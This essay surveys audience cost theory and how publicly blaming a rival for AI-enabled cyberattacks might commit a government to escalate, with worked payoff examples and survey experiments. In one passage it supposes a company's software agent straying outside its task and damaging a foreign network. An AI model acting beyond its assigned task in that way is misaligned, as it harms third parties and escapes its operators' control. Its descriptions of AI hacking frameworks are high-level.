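# Public attribution of AI-enabled attacks between rival states: audience costs and escalation

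## What are audience costs, public attribution and escalation?

Public attribution is an official public statement that a named state was responsible for an attack. Governments have made such statements about foreign hackers for more than a decade. In 2014, for example, the United States indicted Chinese army officers for breaking into American companies. In the autumn of 2026, several governments announced that intruders using AI tools had attacked their networks, and some did not say who the intruders were.

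Canada, for example, has not identified the attackers who entered its government networks. Its foreign minister said on 30 November that they appeared to be using AI-enabled tools, and the prime minister, Mark Carney, confirmed the next day that data had been compromised (ABC News, *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack*, 2026). Britain had not named a suspect either after an attack on its welfare department (Martin, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, 2026). A spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, declined to say who was behind an October attack there (Xinhua, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October*, 2026). The FBI also identified nobody in its 5 December warning about AI-driven campaigns against government bodies (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*,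 2026).

A government may keep quiet about an attack because investigators don't know who did it, or because they know and don't want to reveal how they found out. It may also want to avoid political pressure to respond. A prime minister who tells the country that a particular rival broke into its ministries will soon be asked what she means to do about it. If she does little, she may look weak, and if she fears looking weak, she may do more than she wanted. This raises the question of whether publicly blaming a rival commits a government to escalate. Audience costs are the central concept in political scientists' theory of how public statements can trap the leaders who make them.

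### Audience costs

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers for publicly committing to a course in a dispute and then backing down. The idea became prominent through Fearon's (1994) *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, which built a formal model of international crises around it. Tomz's (2007) *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* studied the idea with survey experiments and limited it to the damage a leader suffers at home for retreating from a threat against another country.

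Suppose a country's coastguard keeps seizing a neighbour's fishing boats. The neighbour's prime minister says on television that the navy will escort the fleet if the coastguard takes one more. The coastguard seizes another, but the navy stays in port, and every news programme replays the prime minister's threat.

The audience cost of the prime minister's broken promise is the difference between her approval and that of an imagined prime minister who also kept the navy idle but never made a promise on television. This second prime minister loses support too, because the country has lost a boat and she has done nothing. If 45 per cent of voters approve of her and only 35 per cent approve of the one who made the promise, the audience cost is ten points. It excludes the support that both leaders lose for giving way on fishing boats.

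Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, a study of crises since 1945, insist on this narrow meaning. They trace it to Fearon, who separated the cost of conceding the thing in dispute, which is the same whenever a leader concedes it, from the extra costs that build up during the crisis. Other scholars have stretched the term to cover any public anger at a leader who fails to defend the nation's honour. Snyder and Borghard accept that such anger can hurt a leader, but argue that it has little to do with the theory because it would arise whether or not the leader had made a threat.

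The ten points can also have more than one source. Some voters mark a leader down for breaking her word (the inconsistency cost), and others for having threatened force at all (the belligerence cost). A survey that compares only the two prime ministers cannot separate these costs. Scholars also disagree about why a broken word should bother voters. The usual explanation is that it damages the country's reputation, but Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) summarises research in which people cared more about whether the leader seemed competent.

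A leader can use audience costs to make her threat easier to believe, if everyone can see that backing down would ruin her. Political scientists call this tying hands, which means signalling resolve by making it damaging to back down later. The economist Thomas Schelling compared it to a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Sinking costs is a different signal, in which a leader spends heavily up front, for example on moving troops to a border, whether or not she later backs down.

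### Who the audience is

In a democracy, the obvious audience is the voters, and the opposition has the most to gain from reminding them of a threat the leader didn't carry out. Weeks (2008) pointed out in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that autocrats have audiences too, because most depend on a circle of powerful people who can remove them. Soviet officials ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the KGB's cooperation, and Argentina's military junta ousted three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983.

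Weeks set three conditions for an audience cost. Some domestic group must be able and willing to act together against the leader. That group must think backing down after a threat is worse than conceding without having made one. Outsiders must also be able to see that punishment is possible. Saddam Hussein's Iraq did not meet the first condition, because he controlled the intelligence services and filled top offices with relatives. Many other autocracies meet all three, so the leader of a rival state accused of an attack may also face punishment at home for backing down.

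Allies are a foreign audience that cannot vote a leader out but can put less weight on her next promise. The rival is also an audience, though it has no reason to punish her for retreating and would usually be pleased. Its attention matters because the threat of punishment at home makes a leader's words more credible only if the rival notices that threat. Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian governments interpret democratic politics in this way.

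### From a machine to a state to a statement

A government has to work out who carried out an attack before it can blame anyone. People tend to use the word "attribution" for three separate steps.

Technical attribution identifies the machines and tools used in an attack. Investigators use server logs, code left behind, the addresses the traffic came from, and habits that recur across break-ins. According to the article *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, identifying the machines is no longer difficult for the most advanced states. The hard part is linking the machines to the people, organisations or states behind them.

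AI tools have made some of the old clues to an attacker's identity less useful. In the Commission attack, the EU's cybersecurity service reportedly found traces of ARTEX, a hacking platform that anyone can download. The FBI has said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, so finding it on a server does little to narrow the list of suspects (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Skill used to be a clue as well, because only well-funded teams could manage certain operations. According to a threat report by the AI company Anthropic, this is no longer true (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). In one case in the report, Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for producing exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. Good code from China is therefore weak evidence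 that the Chinese government was involved.

Political attribution identifies the state responsible for an attack. A state may be responsible because its government ordered the operation, paid a contractor to carry it out, encouraged sympathetic hackers, or left criminals on its territory alone. The evidence comes mostly from people and institutions, and includes intercepted messages, informants, payments, and a match between what the intruders took and what a particular government wanted to know. It seldom amounts to proof. Intelligence agencies usually rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high, and two agencies can reach different levels of confidence from the same evidence.

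Very occasionally, the evidence of who is responsible is overwhelming. In April 2018 Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car beside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. They also found a receipt for a taxi from the men's barracks to a Moscow airport, a kind of physical evidence that a remote intrusion does not leave.

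The Dutch government still waited until October to tell the public. Public attribution is a separate decision, and it requires either evidence that a government can safely publish or enough trust that people will take its word. Publishing evidence can show the attacker which of its servers the victim has been watching. However, according to the legal scholar Eichensehr (2020), those who attribute attacks hope to gain stronger defences, deterrence, and less conflict over cyberspace.

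A government that is sure who attacked it has alternatives to public attribution. Private attribution means telling the suspected state, or allies, who was responsible. Disclosure without attribution means announcing an attack without naming the attacker, as Canada did on 30 November. Security companies and researchers also publish accusations, often before any government does. These are not public attributions in the strict sense, because they do not come from a government, but they can make it harder for governments to stay silent.

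### Escalation

Escalation is a response more severe than the steps already taken. Responses fall into three levels. The mildest are diplomatic and economic measures, such as protests, expulsions of diplomats, criminal charges against named officers, and sanctions. Cyber retaliation is the next level, in which the victim breaks into or disrupts the rival's networks. Military force is the highest level.

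Escalation is defined relative to what came before, so small steps can qualify. Imposing sanctions after only issuing a statement is an escalation, even without military force. Another round of sanctions no harsher than the last is a response but not an escalation. A public accusation can itself be an escalation if the government had previously complained only in private.

The levels rank responses by how serious they are politically, which does not always match the damage they do. A cyber operation that cut the power to a city's hospitals could kill more people than a missile aimed at an empty runway. The targeted government might well treat the cyber operation as an armed attack, so the boundary between cyber retaliation and force is unclear in such cases.

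The accused state can escalate too, but its usual reply is verbal. Finnemore and Hollis (2020) observe in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* that accused states uniformly deny the charge or decline to comment, and carry on as before. Some go further and make a counter-accusation, a public claim that the accuser did the same or worse.

### AI-enabled attacks

An AI-enabled attack is a cyber intrusion or influence operation in which AI systems did a substantial part of the work. The FBI's December warning uses "SI-enabled" to mean the same thing. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that an executive order prescribes for US agencies.

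An intrusion is unauthorized access to a computer system. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents involving what it calls agentic offensive frameworks. These software tools use AI agents to carry out successive stages of an intrusion. ARTEX, for example, uses commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses. The FBI has seen some intrusions go from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Using a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email does not meet the definition.

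Many cases will be harder to classify, because the victim sees the effects of an attack and has to infer how the attacker worked. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, first told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the welfare department attack indicated AI tools, then said later in the same answer that he was confirming their use. His office used only the word "suggested". Neither said whether AI had helped human hackers or run the attack itself.

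An influence operation tries to change what people believe or how they vote. AI systems may write the posts, clone a politician's voice or run thousands of false accounts. Such a campaign doesn't have to involve a break-in, so there may be no server logs to examine. Investigators look instead at who opened the accounts and who paid.

In both kinds of attack, someone decides to attack. An AI system can also cause harm that no state intended, for instance when a company's software agent strays outside its task and damages a foreign network. The victim may reasonably blame the company, or the government that failed to regulate it, but there is no hostile act to attribute. If a state launches an AI agent against one target and the agent spreads to others, that is still an attack by the state, although the state may truthfully say that it never meant to do so much damage.

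### Accusations and threats

Audience cost theory is about threats, which are conditional promises about what a state will do if a rival acts. In its standard version, as *The Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* puts it, a leader incurs audience costs when she backs down from fighting in a crisis that she herself started. An accusation is instead a claim about what a rival has already done. When a government blames a rival for a cyberattack, the rival moved first and the government may have promised nothing.

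In the fishing boat example, if the prime minister had said only that the neighbour's coastguard had seized a boat, she would not have broken her word by keeping the navy idle. Voters might be furious with her, but on the narrow definition an accusation alone produces no audience cost.

Officials usually accompany an accusation with a vague threat that there will be consequences. Snyder and Borghard found that such vagueness is normal in crises. Leaders prefer to warn of unspecified "grave consequences" because this leaves them room to retreat, and they can later claim to have carried out the threat by some minor measure such as boycotting the Olympics. A government that has promised consequences for a hack could likewise sanction a handful of officers and say it has kept its promise.

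Naming the attacker may put pressure on a leader even if she has made no threat. Once voters know which rival broke into a ministry, those who already favour a tough line may demand punishment, and a leader who refuses will lose support. Strictly speaking, she loses it because they think her policy is weak, as the silent prime minister did, rather than because she broke her word. Careful wording can keep a leader from breaking her word, but it won't help much if the pressure comes from the public knowing who the attacker was. In that case, a government in Canada's position would have a reason to withhold the name even after it was sure.

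## How could a public accusation commit a government to escalate?

An accusation commits a government to escalate if it makes restraint more damaging to the government than retaliation. Few leaders would choose a war over a hacked ministry, so the accusation would have to make restraint much more damaging than it would otherwise be. Fearon's work on crises is the standard explanation of how a public statement can do this, but it concerns threats. Whether it also applies to accusations depends on what else the government has said and who was listening.

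### Why a public stake makes a threat believable

Each government in a dispute knows its own willingness to fight, which political scientists call resolve, but can only guess at its rival's. A government gains by looking more resolved than it is, because the rival may then give way. As Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, a government that would back down has as much incentive to say it will fight as one that means it. The rival therefore learns nothing from the statement alone.

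Fearon argued in 1994 that a threat becomes believable when backing down from it in public would hurt the leader who made it. He modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest that either side can leave at any time. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as long as the public confrontation continues. Leaders who care little about the dispute back down early, while that cost is low. A leader who is still holding out after several weeks probably does care, and the rival can take that into account when deciding whether to give way.

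The growing political penalty for backing down also changes what a leader wants to do. At the start she may have preferred conceding to fighting. After weeks of speeches, conceding may hurt her more than a war would, and she will then fight over something she would once have given up. If both leaders reach that point, neither will back down.

Fearon argues that once a crisis has begun, the visible balance of military power has no direct effect on who gives way, because both leaders took it into account before they got involved. The outcome depends instead on which leader has the stronger domestic audience. A democracy in a public confrontation with an autocracy should therefore be less likely to back down, although Weeks's work on autocrats' inner circles weakens that contrast.

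*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares tying hands in this way with sinking costs, such as by mobilising troops. The leader pays the same amount whether or not she later fights, so mobilising leaves her as free to retreat as before. The rival still learns something, because a government that cared little would not have spent the money.

Leaders in Fearon's model do better on average by tying their hands than by mobilising, because a leader whose threat works incurs no audience cost, whereas money spent on mobilising is gone. But tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, because some rivals will press on anyway and face a leader who would now lose more by retreating than by fighting. Leaders in the model don't bluff with either kind of signal. A leader who meant to fight would send a signal too strong for a bluffer to copy, so the rival would not believe anything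 weaker. Fearon acknowledged that this logic does not hold in every real crisis.

There is some evidence that politicians interpret these signals as the theory assumes. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Both kinds of signal affected how resolved the politicians thought a leader was, and members of the public reacted in the same way. However, answers to a questionnaire may not match decisions made in a crisis.

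### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A rival has broken into a government's ministries, and the government is deciding whether to respond with military force. Fighting is worth −3 to it, after counting the lives and money lost and the satisfaction of punishing the rival. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the government does nothing.

Now suppose that the prime minister has promised on television to use force, and that voters will punish her if she doesn't. If her audience cost is 1, retreat is worth −1. That is better than the −3 she gets from fighting, so she retreats. If her audience cost is 4, retreat is worth −4, so she fights. She ends up with −3, though she would have had 0 if she had never made the promise. The tipping point is an audience cost of 3, equal to her loss from fighting.

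Sinking costs could not have committed her to fighting in this way. If she had spent 4 on putting her forces on alert, fighting would be worth −7 and retreating −4, so she would still retreat.

Real governments can do more than fight or retreat. Suppose this one can make a limited cyber reply, such as wiping some of the servers the intruders used. The reply itself has a payoff of −1, and it satisfies enough voters to cut the audience cost from 4 to 0.5. The total payoff is −1.5, which is better than either fighting or retreating, so the government is no longer committed to fight.

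| | No audience cost | Audience cost of 1 | Audience cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Retreat | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Limited cyber reply | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Best choice without the cyber reply | Retreat | Retreat | Fight |
| Best choice with the cyber reply | Retreat | Retreat | Cyber reply |

The television promise still leads the government to escalate, though less than the prime minister threatened. The government attacks the rival's servers, whereas without the promise it would have done nothing.

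The result also depends on the cyber reply having a low cost and being popular. If the cost of the reply and the remaining audience cost totaled more than 3, perhaps because the rival was likely to hit back hard, the government would go back to fighting. Survey researchers have tested whether voters would accept a cyber reply so readily.

### From accusation to commitment

A public accusation can make restraint more politically damaging for the accusing government, but only under certain conditions. The accusation cannot be a threat by itself because it is about something that has already happened.

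A public accusation most clearly commits a government that has already drawn a red line. Suppose a prime minister said in the spring that her country would use force against any state that shut down its hospitals, and in the autumn hackers shut one down. Until she names a state, she can say that nobody knows whether the threat applies. Once she names one, she has told voters that the condition is met, and she breaks her word if she does nothing. The audience cost comes from the spring threat, and the accusation removes her excuse for not acting on it. This happens only if the threat was public and specific and the attack is clearly the kind she meant. Otherwise, she may argue that a few hours without computers is not a shutdown.

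A leader can also make a promise along with the accusation, and how far it commits her depends on what she promises. If she says that the rival's ambassador will leave within a week, she will suffer politically if he is still there a month later, as long as the opposition or the press is keeping track. Expelling him fulfills the promise, so it doesn't commit her to anything harsher. A promise of unspecified consequences commits her to even less.

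Public anger can push a leader to go beyond anything she has promised. If naming the rival makes voters so angry that she would lose 4 by doing nothing, she will fight, by the same arithmetic as before. That loss is not an audience cost, because she would not be breaking a promise. Anger has this effect only if voters are angrier for knowing who the attacker was, want a tougher response than she does, and blame her for not providing it. Some voters may instead rally behind her or lose interest within days.

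A government that expects an accusation to anger its public and doesn't want to retaliate can choose not to name the attacker. The governments that do accuse a rival will therefore tend to be those that were willing to respond anyway or that expected a calm public. A long record of accusations without escalation would not prove that accusing a rival is harmless, since it would leave out the governments that stayed silent because they thought it dangerous.

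The last source of pressure is a government's reputation among its allies. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, summarises Schelling's view that breaking a promise to one ally does a state more harm when it has made many such promises, because the other allies may start to doubt theirs. An accusation puts this reputation at risk if the victim is an ally that the government has promised to defend from cyberattack. It may also do so if the government persuaded its allies to join in the accusation and they suffered for it, for instance by losing trade. But allies push a government to escalate only if they want a firm response. Many would rather avoid a confrontation and would press for restraint.

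These pressures can add up. The prime minister in the worked example could still do nothing if she faced only a half-forgotten red line worth 1.5 or only public anger worth 2, but she would fight if she faced both, which total 3.5.

### When tied hands make war more likely

A government that has committed itself to retaliate may never have to, because the rival may believe the commitment and stay away. It is therefore harder to tell whether tying hands makes war more or less likely overall than whether it traps a leader. Sawada and colleagues study the overall effect with a model in which a challenger may try to take something a defender holds. A strongly resolved defender will fight if attacked, while a weakly resolved one would rather concede, and the challenger doesn't know which kind it faces. Some challengers want the prize enough to attack even if they are certain the defender will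 fight.

In this model, large audience costs can help challengers tell strong defenders from weak ones. If weak defenders are unwilling to make promises they would regret, only strong defenders make promises, and war is no more likely than if defenders had signalled by sinking costs. But if most challengers would stay away when sure that the defender would fight, a weak defender gains on average by tying its hands with a promise, because the promise usually deters them. When it meets a challenger that nothing can deter, it has to fight a war that it would have avoided by conceding.

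Small audience costs cause a different problem. Weak defenders can bluff because they lose little by backing down. Challengers know this, so some attack to find out whether the defender is bluffing. Sometimes the defender is strong, and the two sides fight a war that would not have happened if the challenger had known that.

In one of the paper's illustrations, a weak defender values the prize at 0.8 and would lose 1.02 by fighting for it, and two-thirds of challengers would stay away if they were sure of a fight. If half of all defenders are weak, the paper's formulas put the risk of war at 17 per cent when defenders signal by sinking costs. The risk is 29 per cent if the largest audience cost a defender can create is 0.6, which is too small to stop weak defenders from bluffing. It is 33 per cent if defenders can create an audience cost of 1.02 or more, because weak defenders then commit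 themselves to fight.

In these figures, audience costs raise the risk of war only relative to sunk costs. If defenders could send no signal at all, the same formulas would give a 40 per cent risk of war, because many more states would mount a challenge.

A government that blames a rival and promises vague consequences is probably closer to the model's case of small audience costs. The rival has reason to doubt the promise and may test it with another intrusion. The comparison is loose, however, because the defender in the model can only fight or concede and always knows who attacked it.

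Sawada and colleagues suggest that a government could signal resolve without committing itself to fight. It would instead commit in advance, by law or through an automated system, to a schedule of visible and costly steps. They cite the American DEFCON alert levels as a partial example, since each level sets out preparations that an enemy can observe. Because the schedule is fixed beforehand, a weak government could not copy a strong one, so even a cheap step would be informative.

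Reiter doubts that governments bind themselves at all. He argues, mainly from Cold War crises, that leaders are so afraid of being dragged into the wrong war that they make commitments they can back out of. If he is right, a leader who blames a rival for a cyberattack will usually word the accusation so that she is free to do very little afterwards. The remaining danger is that a deliberately vague statement commits her to more than she intended.

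### The commitment trap

The political scientist Scott Sagan (2000) argued in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* that vague threats can commit a government to escalate. He examined the American policy of calculated ambiguity, under which officials would not say how the United States would answer a chemical or biological attack but hinted at nuclear weapons. In 1996 the defence secretary, William Perry, repeated an earlier warning that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating".

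Sagan called the danger a commitment trap. If an enemy used chemical weapons in spite of such a warning, the president would feel compelled to order a nuclear strike to protect his reputation for keeping commitments, even if he would otherwise have chosen not to. This pressure to follow through makes the threat both a deterrent and a danger. Sagan restated the argument in a later exchange with a critic, *Responding to Chemical and Biological Threats*, saying that nuclear threats should make an attack less likely by raising the enemy's estimate of the chance of nuclear retaliation, but that they also have a serious drawback.

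The policy's supporters pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq did not use its chemical weapons, but Sagan thought nobody could know whether American threats were the reason. President George Bush had privately ruled out nuclear retaliation while staying ambiguous in public, and he and his national security adviser later said so in their memoirs. Sagan worried that enemies would now suspect a bluff, so future officials would have to make more explicit threats. A government that promises consequences after every hack and then does little may have the same problem. To make its next warning credible, it may have to name a measure that it would rather not carry out.

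Political scientists have since tested the commitment trap in a survey experiment with 1,001 American adults. All of them read about a fictional President Smith, who announced on social media that North Korea was about to launch a chemical attack. One group read only that announcement. A second group read a version in which Smith also made an ambiguous threat, worded much like Perry's, and said that all military options were on the table. A third group read a version in which he explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. In every version, North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith responded with either nuclear or conventional force, and the respondents rated his handling of the crisis.

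When Smith broke an ambiguous threat by responding with conventional force, his approval was not detectably lower than if he had made no threat. It was significantly lower when he broke an explicit threat of a nuclear strike. Among people who had read the ambiguous threat, he lost more support by ordering a nuclear strike than by holding back. Neither kind of threat made people more likely to want nuclear weapons used.

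One possible explanation was that respondents had missed the hint in the ambiguous threat, so the researchers tested this in a smaller experiment with 151 people. Those who read the ambiguous threat thought a nuclear response almost as likely as did those who read the explicit one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Readers of the ambiguous threat had apparently understood the hint without treating it as a promise.

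This finding should reassure leaders who attach vague warnings to an accusation. It fits Susan Martin's earlier objection to Sagan, that a state loses its reputation by failing to punish, not by choosing a different punishment. But Smith "backed down" by launching a conventional military strike, which is much more than most governments do about a hack, so the finding doesn't show that voters would be satisfied with sanctions on a few intelligence officers. The experiment also measured only American opinion, and allies may judge differently. A president who wrongly believed that voters would punish him for backing down could still feel compelled to escalate.

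### Blaming the wrong state

The discussion so far has assumed that the government knows who attacked it, but often it is only fairly sure. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) describes a hypothetical theft of secret fighter jet plans from an American contractor. The intrusion seems to come from China, but other states could easily have made it look that way. In 1998 American officials suspected Iraq of Solar Sunrise, a series of intrusions into US military networks that turned out to be the work of independent hackers.

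*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) models a defender that several states could attack. The defender may see nothing, a clue that points more or less clearly to one state, or a false alarm. It estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty, and retaliates if the benefit of punishing a guilty state outweighs the expected harm of hitting an innocent one.

In the first example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. One clue makes it 76 per cent sure that Israel is responsible, and another makes it certain that Saudi Arabia is. Iran retaliates in both cases, which deters some attacks, but it will punish Israel for a Saudi attack nearly a quarter of the times it sees the first clue.

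Iran then gets better at detecting Israeli attacks, but many of the newly detected ones look Saudi. When Iran sees the Saudi clue, it is now only 50 per cent sure that Saudi Arabia attacked, so it no longer retaliates in those cases. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity, which makes the Israeli clue less reliable too, because more of the attacks that produce it are Saudi. Iran's confidence in that clue falls to 67 per cent, and it stops retaliating altogether. Both states now attack whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

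Better evidence about a single attacker can also make an attack more likely. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack that contains it is certainly North Korean, but an attack without it now looks more like a false alarm. In the example, the United States becomes half as likely to retaliate when the code is missing, and the probability that North Korea attacks rises from 25 to 33 per cent. Other improvements, such as reducing false alarms, always help in the model.

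Having a limited way to reply may also make a government less able to deter attacks. In the worked example, the prime minister could avoid fighting by making a limited cyber reply. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a defender with a weaker weapon will sometimes use it instead of a stronger one, especially when it isn't sure who attacked. Attackers therefore expect a milder punishment and may attack more often. The defender can gain by ruling out the weaker weapon in advance, and adding a more destructive one always strengthens deterrence. The model ends when the defender retaliates, so it leaves out any response by the punished state.

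In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues advise retaliating hard when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. They warn that hitting back after every attack could punish the wrong state and escalate into a catastrophic conflict. A government can follow this advice only if it is free to wait for better evidence. A prime minister who has publicly named a rival and promised force has given up much of that freedom. If new evidence points to someone else, she must either admit the mistake or punish a state she now doubts is guilty.

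Other states can exploit a government's public commitment to retaliate. Baliga and colleagues find that an attacker choosing a state to impersonate will tend to pick one that attacks often or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. In their model, the impersonator only wants to avoid punishment. If a government has publicly committed to retaliate against a particular rival, a third state that wants the two to fight has an additional reason to attack in the rival's name.

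## Do leaders pay for making threats and then backing down?

The traps that Fearon and Sagan described work only if someone would punish a leader for breaking her word and she knows it. Participants in survey experiments do give lower ratings to leaders who back down. Scholars have found very little of this punishment in real crises, and they disagree about whether that is because voters don't care or because leaders avoid provoking them.

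### Tomz's experiment

Tomz ran his experiment in an internet survey of 1,127 American adults. Everyone read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. He randomly varied details, including whether a dictator or an elected government led the attacking country, why it had invaded, how strong its army was, and whether its victory would hurt the United States.

The respondents then read one of several accounts of what the American president did. In one, he said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he said that American forces would push the invaders out if the attack continued, but he sent no troops when it did. Both accounts ended with the invader in control of its neighbour, so they differed only in what the president had said. Respondents rated how he had handled the situation.

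Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher for the president who made the empty threat. In other versions, the gap widened the further he went before backing down, for example by sending troops to the region. The gap appeared across the different kinds of attacker and was larger among politically active people, who are the most likely to cause a president trouble. Tomz also found some preliminary evidence that people disapproved because they thought an empty threat damaged the reputation of the country or its leader.

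The gap appeared in so many versions of the story that it probably isn't an accident of one scenario. Its size is harder to interpret. Respondents read about the threat and the retreat within a few sentences of each other, with no opposition speeches, no explanation from the president and no other news. The president who stayed out had also announced what he would do and then done it, so part of the 16 points may be credit for keeping his word. And someone who disapproves of how a president handled one foreign crisis may still vote for him.

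### What voters punish

The 16 points also mix two kinds of disapproval. In the fishing boat example, 45 per cent of voters approved of the silent prime minister and 35 per cent approved of the one who broke her promise. Suppose pollsters had also asked about the second prime minister on the evening of her broadcast, before anyone knew what the navy would do, and 41 per cent approved. Four of the ten lost points would then be a belligerence cost, meaning disapproval of her for threatening force at all. Only the other six would be an inconsistency cost, meaning disapproval of her for breaking her promise.

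In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger used an experiment to separate disapproval of making a threat from disapproval of backing down. They concluded that experiments like Tomz's may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, because some of the disapproval is for the threat itself. People who dislike military force tended to disapprove of the threat, while hawks tended to disapprove of the retreat.

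A leader incurs a belligerence cost as soon as she makes a threat and can't recover it by fighting, so it works more like sinking costs and does not tie her hands. In the example, only six of the ten points depend on what the prime minister does next. A leader whose supporters are mostly doves may therefore find it hard to commit herself by making threats, even if the threats are very unpopular.

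Leaders can also explain why they backed down. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that a president who justified his retreat by citing new information lost much less support. The president in Tomz's experiment gives no reason, which would be odd for a real president. But respondents in an experiment don't hear anyone dispute the explanation. In a real crisis, the opposition would ask to see the new information, and a leader who said it was secret might not get the same benefit.

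People also dislike inconsistency when a leader becomes more warlike than she promised to be. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues (2015) asked samples of people in the United States and elsewhere about presidents who changed course. Presidents lost support both for "backing out" (abandoning a threat) and for "backing in" (entering a conflict after promising to stay out), but they lost more for backing out. A president who backs in has made no threat for doves to object to, so at least part of what Tomz measured is a dislike of broken promises.

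### What the rival sees

Snyder and Borghard doubted that rivals, particularly authoritarian ones, understand a leader's domestic politics well enough for audience costs to affect them. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this by reversing Tomz's design so that the respondents lived in the threatened country.

In October 2025, researchers asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a dispute in 2035 over a US military base in Country B. Country B's rival, Country A, objected to the base. About half of the respondents read that Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force unless the Americans withdrew, and the rest read that he made no threat. In both versions, the United States then said it would keep the base, and Country A did nothing. The researchers also varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship.

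Respondents guessed whether the people of Country A approved of their leader. They expected his approval to be 28.6 points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. Before learning how the dispute ended, they also judged how likely Country A was to attack. The threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points if Country A was a democracy and 23.7 points if it was a dictatorship. The type of government made no significant difference to either result.

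Ordinary people on the receiving end do expect a leader to suffer for an empty threat. That doesn't show that audience costs made the threat believable. A leader who threatens force over a base also reveals that he cares about it, and respondents may have taken him more seriously for that reason alone. They were also guessing what "the people" of a dictatorship thought, although a handful of generals may decide whether the dictator keeps his job. Officials, who would have to interpret a real threat, may judge it differently.

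If audience costs are the main reason people believe threats, public threats should be much more believable than private ones, which a leader can abandon without voters knowing. Experiments have found only a small difference. Takei (2024), in *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, showed 1,203 Americans descriptions of crises in which many features varied at once, and asked them how likely a country was to stand firm. Both kinds of threat raised their estimates, public threats slightly more. How much public threats raised them depended on the leader's situation at home, which Takei took as a sign of audience costs.

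In another experiment of this type, respondents found precise threats more credible than vague ones. They found threats less credible when the leader justified them by the need to protect a reputation. There was little evidence that it mattered whether the leader made the threat in public.

Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 for *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019). They found that the White House's view of Soviet resolve responded most to Soviet actions, and more to private statements than to public ones. One reason is that governments make so many public statements that it's hard to tell which are serious. The study covers a single crisis, and Americans could not easily observe Soviet leaders' domestic audience. A democratic leader's public threats might have carried more weight.

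### Threats in real crises

Snyder and Borghard searched the histories of crises since 1945 for leaders and voters who had behaved as audience cost theory predicts, and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders seldom make threats that could trap them. In an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a commitment the leader didn't already have. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had nearly always decided to fight beforehand. Most of the others kept their options open so that they could use threats to find out how far the rival would go, and then act on what they learned.

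Leaders who retreat can usually find a way to explain it. They can say that the rival's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that they are deferring to neutral countries. They can also say that they got something in return. Germany did this in 1911, when it took territory in central Africa in exchange for dropping its objections to French control of Morocco. Sometimes the rival helps them save face because it wants them to retreat.

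Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed a fight punished its leader for failing to start one. This fits poorly with audience cost theory. Tomz had expected audience costs to be larger when people had good reasons to stay out, because that is when a threat looks most foolish. In the historical record, such people seem to have been relieved when their leaders backed down.

Case studies of crises show how hard it is to separate anger at a broken threat from anger at a policy. In 1956 the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, sent troops to retake the Suez Canal from Egypt, then halted them within days under American pressure. He resigned two months later, citing ill health. Some Britons were furious that he had invaded and others that he had stopped, and both groups could have been angry without a broken threat. Jimmy Carter lost the 1980 election while Iran was still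 holding American diplomats hostage, and after eight servicemen had died in a failed attempt to rescue them. Voters had many reasons to be unhappy with him, regardless of any threats he had made.

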